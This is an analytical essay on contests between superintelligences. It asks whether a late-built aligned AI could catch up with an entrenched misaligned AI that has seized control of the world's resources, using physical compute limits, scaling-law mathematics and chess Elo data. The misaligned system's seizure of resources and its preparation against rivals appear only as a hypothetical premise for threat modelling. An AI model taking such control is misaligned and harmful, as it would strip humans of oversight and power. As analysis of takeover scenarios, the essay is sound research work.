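# Technology ceilings and intelligence ceilings in contests between superintelligent AIs

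## The two ceilings and the contest they bear on

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Researchers call such a system aligned when it pursues the goals its developers intended, and misaligned when it pursues other goals.

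Suppose a misaligned superintelligence (the entrenched system) takes control of the world's main resources, and someone later builds an aligned one (the latecomer). The entrenched system has had time to gather computers, factories and energy, invent new technologies, and prepare for rivals. The question is whether the latecomer can ever match it.

One reason it might is that inventions may run out. New technologies have often destabilized those in power, and the philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how early events could fix the long-term future, that this would stop once a society had discovered essentially everything it could, removing a threat to an entrenched ruler. MacAskill also thinks early control can reinforce itself, since a government that secures its position for ten years can use those years to secure the next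 twenty, and then the next forty. But once the ruler has nothing left to discover, a rival that survives and keeps learning would eventually know everything the ruler knows, and the ruler would lose its technological lead. Whether the two would then be equals depends on whether the one with more computers would still be smarter.

### Three different ceilings

A side reaches the technology ceiling when it knows how to build everything that is physically possible and feasible, so further research yields nothing new. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defined technological maturity as having capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". His examples of what a mature civilisation could do include settling space with self-replicating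 probes, redesigning human biology and building hardware powerful enough to emulate whole brains. Bostrom also proposed the hypothesis, described in the EA Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture*, that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow if scientific and technological effort never ceases. The conjecture doesn't specify when this would happen, who would get there first, or whether the leader would let anyone else follow.

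A side that has reached the technology ceiling is technologically mature, but it may not have built everything it knows how to build, so two mature sides can own very different amounts of hardware.

The intelligence ceiling is the point, if there is one, beyond which more compute (computing power, counted in operations) no longer makes a mind better at anything. People can confuse it with the technology ceiling because AI design is a technology. A side at the technology ceiling has the best possible algorithms and chips, so it gets as much ability from each unit of compute as physics permits. It can still have ten times as much compute as its rival, or only a tenth as much.

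Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes these limits in his list of what could halt a process in which AI systems design ever better successors. One limit is on intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unbalanced game, and might face prediction problems too chaotic to solve. Another limit is on intelligence per unit of resource. The galaxy has some 200 billion stars, and a mind that ran on all its resources might be more intelligent than one that ran on a single star, even if both had perfect algorithms and hardware. Ord states this conditionally, since the two minds would be equally able if a single star were enough to reach the intelligence ceiling.

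Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. An idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but, as Genewein and colleagues explain, no computer can run it exactly. Physical machines therefore stay below this maximum. Algorithms that approximate AIXI from below can keep improving with more compute, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains. This supports the entrenched system less than it may seem to, because the score averages over every computable world, and an improvement spread across all of them could help very little in the one where the contest takes place.

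*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that useful intelligence tops out early. In its simulation, agents search for improvements by testing hypotheses, and a perfect oracle does only 1.02 to 1.12 times as well as a superintelligent agent. But intelligence helps in that model only by reducing the number of tests wasted on dead ends. The paper acknowledges that the model leaves out carrying lessons from one test to another, shrinking the search by abstraction, and strategic lookahead. Those abilities would probably matter most against an opponent, so the small margin is weak evidence about how much intelligence would matter in a contest.

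The task ceiling is the best possible performance in a particular task or contest. Noughts and crosses has a low one. Two perfect players always draw, even if one has a billion times more compute. Ability beyond a task ceiling doesn't help in that task, but it may help a great deal in others, so finding a task ceiling does not establish an intelligence ceiling.

### Compute, scaling laws and Elo ratings

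AI developers use compute both to train models and to run them. Training compute builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over very large amounts of data. Inference compute runs the finished model, and using more of it lets one model think longer or more copies run side by side. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimated that the raw compute in notable frontier training runs had grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010.

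Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware per dollar, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to about tenfold growth a year, though they warn that each factor is uncertain. A side with a tenth of its rival's hardware can keep up as long as its algorithms are ten times as efficient. At the technology ceiling, both sides have the best possible algorithms and chips, so the ratio of their effective compute equals the ratio of the hardware and energy they own. That ceiling seems far off, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the upper bound on algorithmic efficiency is very far above current levels.

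A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that predicts a model's performance from its compute, size or data. For example, if a model's error is a × C^(−b), where C is compute and a and b are fitted constants, then each tenfold increase in C multiplies the error by the same fraction, 10^(−b). Genewein and colleagues describe such laws as highly predictive over a limited range, and cite cases in which simple ones break down. A fit over the measured range cannot by itself establish what happens many orders of magnitude beyond it.

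For contests the usual yardstick is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, or a score of about 91%. A lead of 200 points means about 76%. Only the difference matters, so a gap of 200 points predicts the same result for beginners as for champions. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model, where the odds of A beating B are A's strength divided by B's. Steady progress in Elo is thus exponential progress in strength, and both descriptions are valid. Strength therefore grows as a power of compute if every tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of Elo points, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026)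 notes.

Elo is an unbounded measure, whereas percent correct is bounded at 100. Ord gives the example of a system approaching perfect reliability, whose average time between failures grows towards infinity while its success rate rises only slowly towards 100%. Scores on a bounded test may level off only because there are no questions left to get right.

### Chess: complete knowledge, unequal play

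Chess is a small world at its technology ceiling. Both players know every rule, see the whole board and can list every legal move, and no research will produce a new piece. The player who searches deeper still tends to win.

The reason is that the number of possible positions multiplies with each move. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a player who has ten options at each ply (one move by one side). Looking four plies ahead means considering up to 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means up to a million, a hundred times the work. When they compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019, they found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 242 Elo points. An older paper, *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), reports an average gain of 200 points for each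 extra ply. Judging by these two figures, one more ply takes roughly seven times the compute.

That record reflects both faster machines and better programs. Holding the program fixed gives a cleaner comparison. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained one neural network through self-play, then rated it with different amounts of search per move in matches against the chess engine Stockfish 13. The table's last column shows the Elo formula's result for each rating gap.

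| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Expected score against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 69% |

The network has the same knowledge of chess in every row. With 100,000 searches a move, it would be expected to score about 99 points out of 100 against itself with 100 searches, if ratings earned against Stockfish carry over to a direct match. Each tenfold increase in searches adds less to the rating than the one before, though the sizes of these steps are rough because each rating rests on 100 games and has a margin of about 50 points either way. At the two largest settings, the search also explored several lines at once, which can weaken play somewhat. In the match behind the last rating, 56 of the 100 games were draws, and draws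 would be expected to become more common as play approaches a task ceiling.

A different ceiling appears when the opponent stops improving. Thompson and colleagues put the best chess program's rating at 3,547 in July 2021, 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. By the Elo formula, that human would score about 2% of the available points against it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* observes that engines may keep improving with exponentially more compute, but that past a certain strength they can already beat any person. An engine that gained another 500 points would win hardly any more games against people, but it would win nearly all the decisive games against its earlier version.

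*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that compute greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, theorem proving and coding, but objects that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in open-ended domains, where reliable information is scarce. This is a serious objection, because no amount of reasoning can recover a fact that nobody has observed. However, a conflict between AI systems would also include many well-structured problems, such as software security, so the objection doesn't settle how far the lesson from chess applies. Chess also understates the weaker side's disadvantage in one respect, because both players start with the same pieces, while a latecomer would start with less.

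### What each combination means for the latecomer

Each ceiling may or may not be in reach, which gives four cases.

| | More compute still adds ability (below the intelligence ceiling) | More compute adds no ability (at the intelligence ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions remain to be found (below the technology ceiling) | The latecomer trails in technology and, if it has less compute, in ability too. A lucky discovery or a better algorithm could still close the gap. | The two minds are equally able but know different things. The latecomer can catch up by research, at the pace that experiments allow. |
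| No inventions remain (at the technology ceiling) | The latecomer knows everything its rival knows. The side with more compute stays smarter, as in chess. | The two sides are equal in knowledge and in ability. Only their holdings and positions differ. |

The bottom-left case threatens the latecomer most. Even when technology is complete, a compute lead is permanent unless the latecomer gains compute. The value of that lead depends on task ceilings. If the activities that decide the contest have low ceilings, both sides reach them and the entrenched system's extra intelligence gives it no further advantage. Its extra intelligence continues to give it an advantage if those activities resemble chess between engines.

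In the top-right case, a mind that cannot get any smarter may still have science left to do because, as Ord remarked about experiments, even an optimal reasoner has to wait for results. The bottom-right case does not guarantee a draw, because an equally able player can lose from a worse starting position, and the entrenched system may hold most of the energy, factories and territory. The two sides may also be in different cases. The intelligence ceiling might require more compute than the latecomer owns, which would leave one side at the ceiling and the other below it.

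All four cases take as given the compute ratio, which is one side's compute divided by the other's. How the entrenched system got its share, and whether the latecomer could seize, buy or build more, are separate questions. Holding the ratio fixed isolates the effect of a lead, whether two to one or a million to one. By contrast, Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that humans have an analogue of any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, if their resources are similar.

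The evidence on which case is real is described here roughly from the most general to the most specific. Physics can show what two sides with identical knowledge could still differ in, such as energy and distance, but not how ability depends on compute. The mathematics of scaling laws shows whether a fixed compute ratio gives a lasting or a fading advantage under each possible curve, but not which curve is true. Game theory and complexity theory can be used to prove that some contests have a task ceiling and that in others more thinking keeps helping, though only for idealised contests. Experiments with game-playing programs measure the value of extra compute directly, in worlds with fixed rules and equal starts. Measurements of language models cover far more general systems, over a range of compute that may end well short of any ceiling. Records of AI systems in hacking, persuasion and forecasting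 involve the methods closest to those of a real struggle, but the opponents have mostly been people or ordinary software. Written arguments and scenarios about a late aligned AI address the contest itself, and they depend most on judgement.

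## Physical limits: what stays unequal when all technology is known

Physics gives a rough idea of how much two technologically mature sides could differ in the hardware they own. The most direct estimate is in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note. It covers three ways to increase effective compute: better software, better chips, and more chips. Forethought measures each gain in orders of magnitude, so the gains can be added together.

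### How much room is left

The software estimate starts from the human brain. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that a person learns everything they know on roughly 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing). They assume that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Forethought compares this with a model that needs 10^29 FLOP to train, a figure it projected in early 2025 from the growth between earlier GPT models. The model needs 100,000 times as much computation, so if each operation is as useful in the model as in the brain, software has at least 5 orders of magnitude left to gain.

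But the brain is probably not the best possible learner. Davidson and Houlden list ways to improve on it and guess a range for the gain from each.

| Possible gain over human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| More training data for each synapse | 10 to 100,000 |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 |
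| Combining the traits that make some people abler than others | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Direct communication between copies instead of language | 3 to 10 |

The widest range comes from a scaling law for language models, which suggests training a model on about 20 data points per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, at one per second. By that rule it is badly undertrained, although Davidson and Houlden concede that the brain may follow a different rule.

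The low ends of these ranges multiply to about 10^4 and the high ends to about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden suspect that some of the gains overlap, so they cut the top figure to 10^10. That leaves 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. Forethought adds the 5 orders of magnitude needed to match the brain, which gives 9 to 15, and takes the midpoint, 12.

For chips, Forethought counts the operations that one joule of energy can pay for. The relevant limit is Landauer's principle, which says that erasing a bit of information always produces some heat. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why: the information has to go somewhere, and if it goes into the random motion of molecules, that motion is heat. The minimum cost of an erasure is

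E = k_B × T × ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, according to Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. One joule therefore pays for about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

Forethought then estimates that an operation erases about 10 bits. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more. At 10 bits per operation, the limit is about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, against roughly 10^13 today. The gap is a factor of 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought reports as 6. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that only about 2 of these orders of magnitude are available within the current way of making chips.

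Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, and computers can avoid most erasure. Lloyd credits Charles Bennett with showing in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps, which lose no information and so need not produce heat. Correcting errors still requires erasure, and Sandberg adds that a computer can't count on undoing what it has learned from an unpredictable outside world. An AI in a conflict would have to watch its opponent, so it could not avoid erasure entirely.

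Colder computers use less energy to erase each bit, but they also shed heat more slowly. At 30 kelvin, erasing a bit takes a tenth of the energy it takes at room temperature, yet each square metre of surface can shed the heat from only a thousandth as many erasures per second. A colder computer therefore needs more space and material to erase bits at the same rate.

The estimate for chip production is based mostly on energy. Data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and AI uses 10 to 20% of that, so AI's share is 0.1 to 0.3%. Forethought supposes this share could grow about 100 times and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000 times, for a combined increase of 300,000 times, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply this by roughly another billion, or 9 more orders of magnitude.

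Software alone therefore has about 12 orders of magnitude left, and software and chip technology together have about 18. Adding chip production brings the total to 23 with Earth's energy or 32 with the Sun's. The software figure is less reliable than the figure for the Sun's output, because it multiplies several guesses, while astronomers have measured the Sun's output.

### Shared knowledge and divided stock

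Forethought uses its estimates to ask how far AI progress could go, and they also support an inference about two rivals. Both sides can use the same software and chip designs, but chips and energy used by one side are unavailable to the other. So about 18 orders of magnitude of the remaining progress could end up common to both sides, while 5 to 14 orders come from chips and energy, which they have to divide.

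The ratio of the two sides' effective compute is roughly a product:

effective compute ratio = software ratio × chip-efficiency ratio × energy ratio

At the technology ceiling, both sides have equally good software and chips, so only the energy ratio remains. Suppose a latecomer starts a million times behind in software, a hundred times behind in chips and a thousand times behind in energy, so its rival has 10^11 times as much effective compute. If the latecomer reaches the best possible software and chips, the gap shrinks to a thousand, and further research can't shrink it more. In the extreme case, one side uses all the Sun's light and the other uses only the light that reaches Earth. Their effective compute would then differ by a factor of about a billion, even with identical technology.

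This inference doesn't depend on the software estimate being right, because the software figure cancels out of the ratio whether it is 6 orders of magnitude or 16. The size of the shared part does affect how capable both sides end up. A latecomer that drew only as much power as AI draws today would have about 10^18 times today's effective compute at the technology ceiling. That might bring it close to the intelligence ceiling, if there is one, depending on how performance rises with compute.

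Two sides have equal chip technology only once both have built the chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* estimates that it would take months to fit new technology into existing factories, many months to print the new chips, and years to build new factories, although better AI might shorten all of these. A latecomer with perfect designs but old chips could be up to 6 orders of magnitude behind on efficiency alone. An entrenched rival might also stop it from building factories at all.

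Reversible computing would change which resources are scarce. If computers needed almost no energy, their speed would depend on how much matter they contained and how much surface was available for cooling. The sides would have to divide those resources too, so some inequality would remain.

### Do trained models count as technology?

The best algorithms clearly belong to "all technology", but it is less clear whether trained models do. If technology includes the training method but not the weights (a trained model's internal numbers), a latecomer at the technology ceiling knows the best training method but still has to do the training. With a thousandth of its rival's compute, it would need almost three years for a training run that takes the rival a day.

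Counting model weights as part of known technology doesn't remove the problem, because there may be no final set of weights to know. A computer of a given size can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best for it. But someone has to find that program, and a bigger computer may have a better one. Below the intelligence ceiling, the side with more compute can always train a better model. A latecomer that stole its rival's largest model would still need hardware to run it, and with less hardware it would have to run the model more slowly or in fewer copies.

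Genewein and colleagues make a related point about AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest possible intelligence score. AIXI is a way of learning, so they compare it with a training method rather than a trained model. A trained model may do better than AIXI on the tasks it was trained for, because it has already learned them.

Better software can make training faster. Davidson and Houlden model a period in which AI improves its own software, and they assume that some of each gain goes into shortening training runs. This assumption barely changes their results. But at the technology ceiling, no such gains are left, and only more hardware can shorten a run of a given size. Training also requires a minimum amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden doubt that anyone could ever train a human-level system on the compute GPT-4 needed for one pass through its network.

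Training only has to be done once, so a latecomer can catch up if a finite amount of training reaches the intelligence ceiling. It finishes later but ends up with an equally good model. If there is no such ceiling, the rival can do a larger run while the latecomer trains.

### What more hardware buys

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages AI has over people that grow with compute. The list also helps show what advantages an AI with more compute would have over one with less, though they don't compare AI systems with each other. The last column of the table is an inference from their list.

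| Advantage over people | What it means | What extra compute adds between two AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Language models can already take in several books in seconds | Watching more of the world at once, if the sensors exist |
| Internal processing speed | Longer chains of thought, or more of them in parallel | Thinking further ahead before acting |
| Working memory | Holding and recalling far more than a person can | Larger models that keep more in view |
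| Substrate independence | Moving from one computer to another | Both sides can move, but one has more places to go |
| Lossless replication | Copying a system along with its memories | Both sides can copy, but one can run more copies |
| Sharing of experience | Copies pool what they learn, even raw training signals | More copies gather more experience to pool |

Extra hardware can be used for speed, copies, larger models or deeper search, but these uses compete for the same chips. Genewein and colleagues note, for instance, that very large models may make it harder to devote compute to long reasoning.

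Davidson and Houlden report a guess by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that a millionfold increase in effective compute might give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. Starting from 30,000 systems that match top human experts and think at 30 times human speed, this would produce 30 million systems at 120 times human speed. Each would be ahead of the top expert by about three times the gap between a top expert and a typical one. The guess is about systems just above human level, and nobody knows whether the same mix of gains would hold many orders of magnitude higher.

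More search does not always help. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. Progress has come from searching better, using learned estimates of which options are worth examining. If two sides had equally good search methods, the outcome would depend on how much it helps to run the search a thousand times longer.

### Why more hardware need not make one smarter mind

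Running more copies of a model does not make any one copy more intelligent, as Genewein and colleagues note, although a large organisation of copies may be far more capable than a single one. Building one bigger mind requires connecting the hardware, and physics makes this hard in two ways.

One limit is the speed of light. Lloyd shows that a computer's energy fixes the maximum number of operations it can do each second. Dividing that energy among more parts makes each part slower and leaves the total unchanged. His "ultimate laptop", with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, could do about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. A bit in it could flip about 10^10 times before a signal crossed from one side to the other, so most of its parts would have to do a very large number of operations without any input from the rest.

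Sandberg applies the same reasoning to minds. A human mind acts as a whole over some hundreds of milliseconds, so a humanlike mind running at normal speed could spread over at most 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. The limit shrinks in proportion to speed, to about 30 kilometres for a mind a thousand times faster and about 30 metres for one a million times faster.

The other is heat. A ball of computing hardware makes heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface, which limits its size. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an essay about planet-sized computers, calculates the limit for a ball that cools only by radiating heat and runs just below the melting point of ordinary matter. Its radius could be at most 29 centimetres at the power density of a modern processor, about 100 watts per cubic centimetre, and 2 kilometres at the power density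 of a human brain.

Slower hardware can be much larger. In one design, running at 3% of full speed cuts the heat to a thousandth and allows a radius of 470 kilometres instead of 470 metres. The larger machine does about 30 million times as much computing in total, but it has far more parts, which can't stay in step with each other. Pumped coolant and large radiators relax the heat limit, but the pipes take up space. The hardware that does the most computing therefore tends to be big, slow and loosely connected.

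Communication delay doesn't rule out a single large mind. Sandberg observes that the brain handles slow connections by leaving quick reactions to local systems that slower systems supervise. He conjectures that minds with many more such layers could grow much larger and still act as one. The higher layers would have to be slow, however.

If the speed of light and the need to remove heat limit how large a mind can be at any given speed, the latecomer needs only enough hardware to build one mind of that size. That mind could be as fast and as tightly connected as any of its rival's. The rival would have many more of them, and could also run larger, slower minds to plan. Its advantage might therefore be smallest in a split-second exchange between two machines and largest in a long campaign across many fronts.

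Copies also get in each other's way. In their model of software research, Davidson and Houlden assume that progress rises with total research effort to the power of 0.6. If so, a thousand times as many AI researchers, with a thousand times as much compute for their experiments, would make progress about 63 times faster. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for this exponent. AI copies that share their memories directly might also coordinate better than human teams do.

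### How much to trust the figures

Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the software limit a massive remaining uncertainty. The largest gain in training efficiency they could find is about 2 orders of magnitude in three years, for reaching GPT-2's level of performance. This is far below the 12 that Forethought expects to be possible. They also name two sceptics, Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that AI could speed up its own software progress for more than about one order of magnitude. This objection concerns the pace of progress and doesn't show that the limit is close. But if the sceptics are right, the technology ceiling could take a long time to reach, and the entrenched system could keep its technological lead for much longer.

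Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will reach the limits he describes. The memory of his ultimate laptop would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and even with a very low error rate, correcting its errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's limit on operations per second by three orders of magnitude when the parts work in parallel and by nine when they work in sequence. For a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, both calculations give about 10^40 operations per second in parallel.

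Sandberg left software out of his calculations. He warned that limits on learning, problem complexity and program reliability might be stricter than the physical ones, and might make some giant computers not worth building.

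## Mathematics of scaling: when a compute lead fades and when it lasts

The value of a thousandfold hardware lead at the technology ceiling depends on how performance scales with compute. A group at MIT worked out in two workshop papers which scaling curves let a lead fade and which preserve it.

### Why the gap first grows and then shrinks

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two AI developers. The poor developer always spends $1,000 on training a model. The rich one starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both, hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper and algorithms get 2.8 times more efficient each year. The poor developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of about 3.9 a year, and the rich one's by about 14.

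Their measure of performance is loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Lower is better. They use the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers fitted to language models in 2022:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute in FLOP. No model can get below a loss of 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss above 1.7 is reducible, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of what remains.

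The two developers start level, and the richer one pulls ahead. But both are approaching the same floor, so the gap must eventually close. The table shows the formula's results for the growth rates above.

| Years after the start | Rich developer's compute lead | Gap in loss, as a share of the reducible loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% |
| 3.3 (the peak) | 70 times | 24% |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 10% |
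| 20 | 100 billion times | 1.4% |

A small gap in loss can still be detectable. Gundlach and colleagues measure this by the number of tokens an ideal observer would need to read to tell, with 95% confidence, which model predicts text better. That number is inversely proportional to the gap. It is about 13 tokens when the gap peaks and about 220 after 20 years, which is still less than a page.

They also convert loss into scores on a standard exam for language models, and the lead again rises and then falls. The lead lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row. The gap closes faster for someone who only wants to run a model, because a tenfold fall in running costs lets them run a model ten times larger for the same money, and training a model that size would take about a hundred times as much compute.

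The argument assumes that models are learning a fixed task. Predicting human text takes a limited set of abilities, and larger models master increasingly rare ones. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for AI systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. This is a large reservation, because a superintelligence would probably learn in those ways.

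### Meek and mighty measures

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a sequel by the same three researchers with Alex Fogelson and Zachary Brown, examines when the argument holds for measures other than loss. It calls a measure meek if the rich and poor developers end up with the same score, and mighty if they don't.

To define this exactly, let P(C) be performance at compute C, and assume that P is smooth and never falls as C rises. Both developers start with compute C₀. The poor one's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the rich one's by a larger factor b, with both factors above 1. The measure is meek if, for every choice of a, b and C₀,

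P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows.

Every other measure that meets the assumptions is mighty, including one whose gap settles at a constant size instead of widening.

The first theorem is that every bounded measure is meek. A quantity that never falls and can't exceed some maximum must approach a limit. Both developers' performance follows the same function of compute, and their compute grows without end, so both approach the same limit and the difference between them shrinks toward zero. The usual example of a bounded measure is percent correct on a test. The theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that it may take a long time.

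An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. If performance equals log C, the rich developer scores t × log b + log C₀ and the poor one scores t × log a + log C₀, so the gap is t × log(b/a), which grows for ever. If performance equals log log C, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio of those two scores. That ratio approaches log b / log a, so the gap settles at log(log b / log a), or about 0.66 with the growth rates in the first paper.

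The proof for other curves plots performance against log log C. The horizontal distance between the two developers then approaches a constant. The gap in performance is this distance multiplied by the average slope of the curve between them, so it shrinks to zero only if the slope does. That happens when performance grows more slowly than log log C. The proof assumes that the slope eventually only rises or only falls, which excludes curves that keep stalling and jumping.

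Few unbounded measures are likely to pass this test, because log log C grows extremely slowly. In base 10, it rises from 1 to 2 as compute rises from 10^10 to 10^100. So in practice, the question is nearly always whether a measure has a maximum.

Compute can't grow exponentially for ever, but another theorem shows that a measure is meek under exponential growth exactly when it is meek under power-law growth, in which the two developers' compute rises as t^a and t^b. The proof only relabels time, since exponential growth in s is power-law growth in t when s = log t. Convergence takes longer under power-law growth.

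### A lead that stays the same size

Both papers study a lead that keeps growing. If two sides are at the technology ceiling and their division of hardware is fixed, the compute ratio r stays constant instead. The derivation below applies the papers' method to that case and is not a result from either paper.

If the latecomer has compute C and its rival has r × C, the performance gap is P(rC) − P(C), where P(C) is performance at compute C. If r is fixed, the two sides stay log r apart on a logarithmic compute axis as C grows, so the gap depends on how steeply performance rises along that axis.

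| How performance grows with compute | Gap at a fixed ratio r | As both sides' compute grows |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a maximum | Depends on the curve | Closes |
| As log log C | log(1 + log r / log C) | Closes very slowly |
| As log C | log r | Stays the same |
| As a power, C^β | (r^β − 1) × C^β | Widens, though the ratio of the two scores stays at r^β |

The dividing line is now log C instead of log log C, so a fixed lead fades on more measures than a growing one does, though it may fade very slowly. Suppose performance grows as log log C, using natural logarithms, and the rival has a thousandfold lead in compute. The performance gap is 0.072 when the latecomer has 10^40 FLOP and 0.049 when it has 10^60, so both sides would need 20 more orders of magnitude of compute to remove about a third of the gap.

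The last column of the table assumes that compute keeps growing. Similarly, in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the poor developer catches up in the long run only if shared progress doesn't fall to zero. At the technology ceiling that progress is zero, so compute can grow only if the sides acquire more hardware and energy, which are finite. Once compute stops growing, the gap stays fixed, even on a bounded measure. If the latecomer scores 95% at that point and its rival scores 99%, those scores stay the same.

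Training is a partial exception, because a side with fixed hardware can still increase its total training compute by training for longer. But the compute available for a decision with a deadline depends on the hardware each side has at that moment.

### What a lead is worth in errors

The size of a gap is easier to judge in errors than in loss. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* shows that when errors are rare, the chance of failing a task is roughly proportional to the reducible loss. Halving the error rate therefore means halving that loss, which takes about 90 times as much training compute under the Chinchilla law. A side with r times its rival's compute then has an error rate lower by a factor of about r^0.154, which is about 1.43 for a tenfold lead and 2.9 for a thousandfold lead.

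Suppose each side has a plan with 1,000 independent steps, and one mistake ruins it. The rival makes an error on 0.1% of steps, and the latecomer, with a tenth of the compute, on 0.143%. The rival's plan then succeeds 37% of the time (0.999^1000), and the latecomer's 24%. If both error rates fall by a factor of 1,000, both plans succeed more than 99.8% of the time.

| Measure | Latecomer, early | Rival, early | Latecomer, later | Rival, later |
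|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per million steps | 1,430 | 1,000 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Success on a 1,000-step plan | 24% | 37% | 99.86% | 99.90% |
| Longest plan that succeeds half the time | 480 steps | 690 steps | 480,000 steps | 690,000 steps |

The middle and bottom rows describe the same two systems. In the middle row, which shows percent correct, the rival's lead almost disappears because the measure has a maximum. In the bottom row, which shows task length, the lead grows from about 210 steps to about 210,000, while the ratio between the two sides stays at 1.43. The lead can keep growing because task length has no maximum.

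Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours, wants fewer mistakes between checks, and will eventually hardly notice the difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will always prefer the expensive model.

A lead therefore fades if the decisive tasks stay the same length. If the leader uses its greater reliability to attempt plans of a million steps, the chances of success return to 37% for the leader and 24% for the latecomer. By the same formula, a tenfold lead adds at most 13 percentage points to the chance that a plan succeeds, whatever the plan's length, and a thousandfold lead adds at most 37.

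Reaching the later columns of the table would take far more compute. Making errors a thousand times rarer takes about 10^19.5 times as much, more than the factor of 10^18 that better software and chips might still provide. Two sides could therefore reach the technology ceiling while the gap in their error rates still mattered a great deal.

### How far to trust the numbers

The result depends heavily on the exponent. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses 0.05, from the first well-known scaling study of language models, published by OpenAI in 2020. At that value, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) puts the 2020 exponent at 0.057 and the Chinchilla exponent at 0.155 to 0.178. Part of the difference is that the 2020 formula has no floor, so its exponent applies to the whole loss, while the Chinchilla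 exponent applies only to the loss above a floor.

| Exponent | Compute needed to halve the error | Fewer errors with a tenfold lead | Fewer errors with a thousandfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 times | 1.12 times | 1.41 times |
| 0.154 | 90 times | 1.43 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.178 | 49 times | 1.51 times | 3.4 times |

A lower exponent favours the latecomer. At 0.05, a thousandfold lead is worth about as much as a tenfold lead at 0.154.

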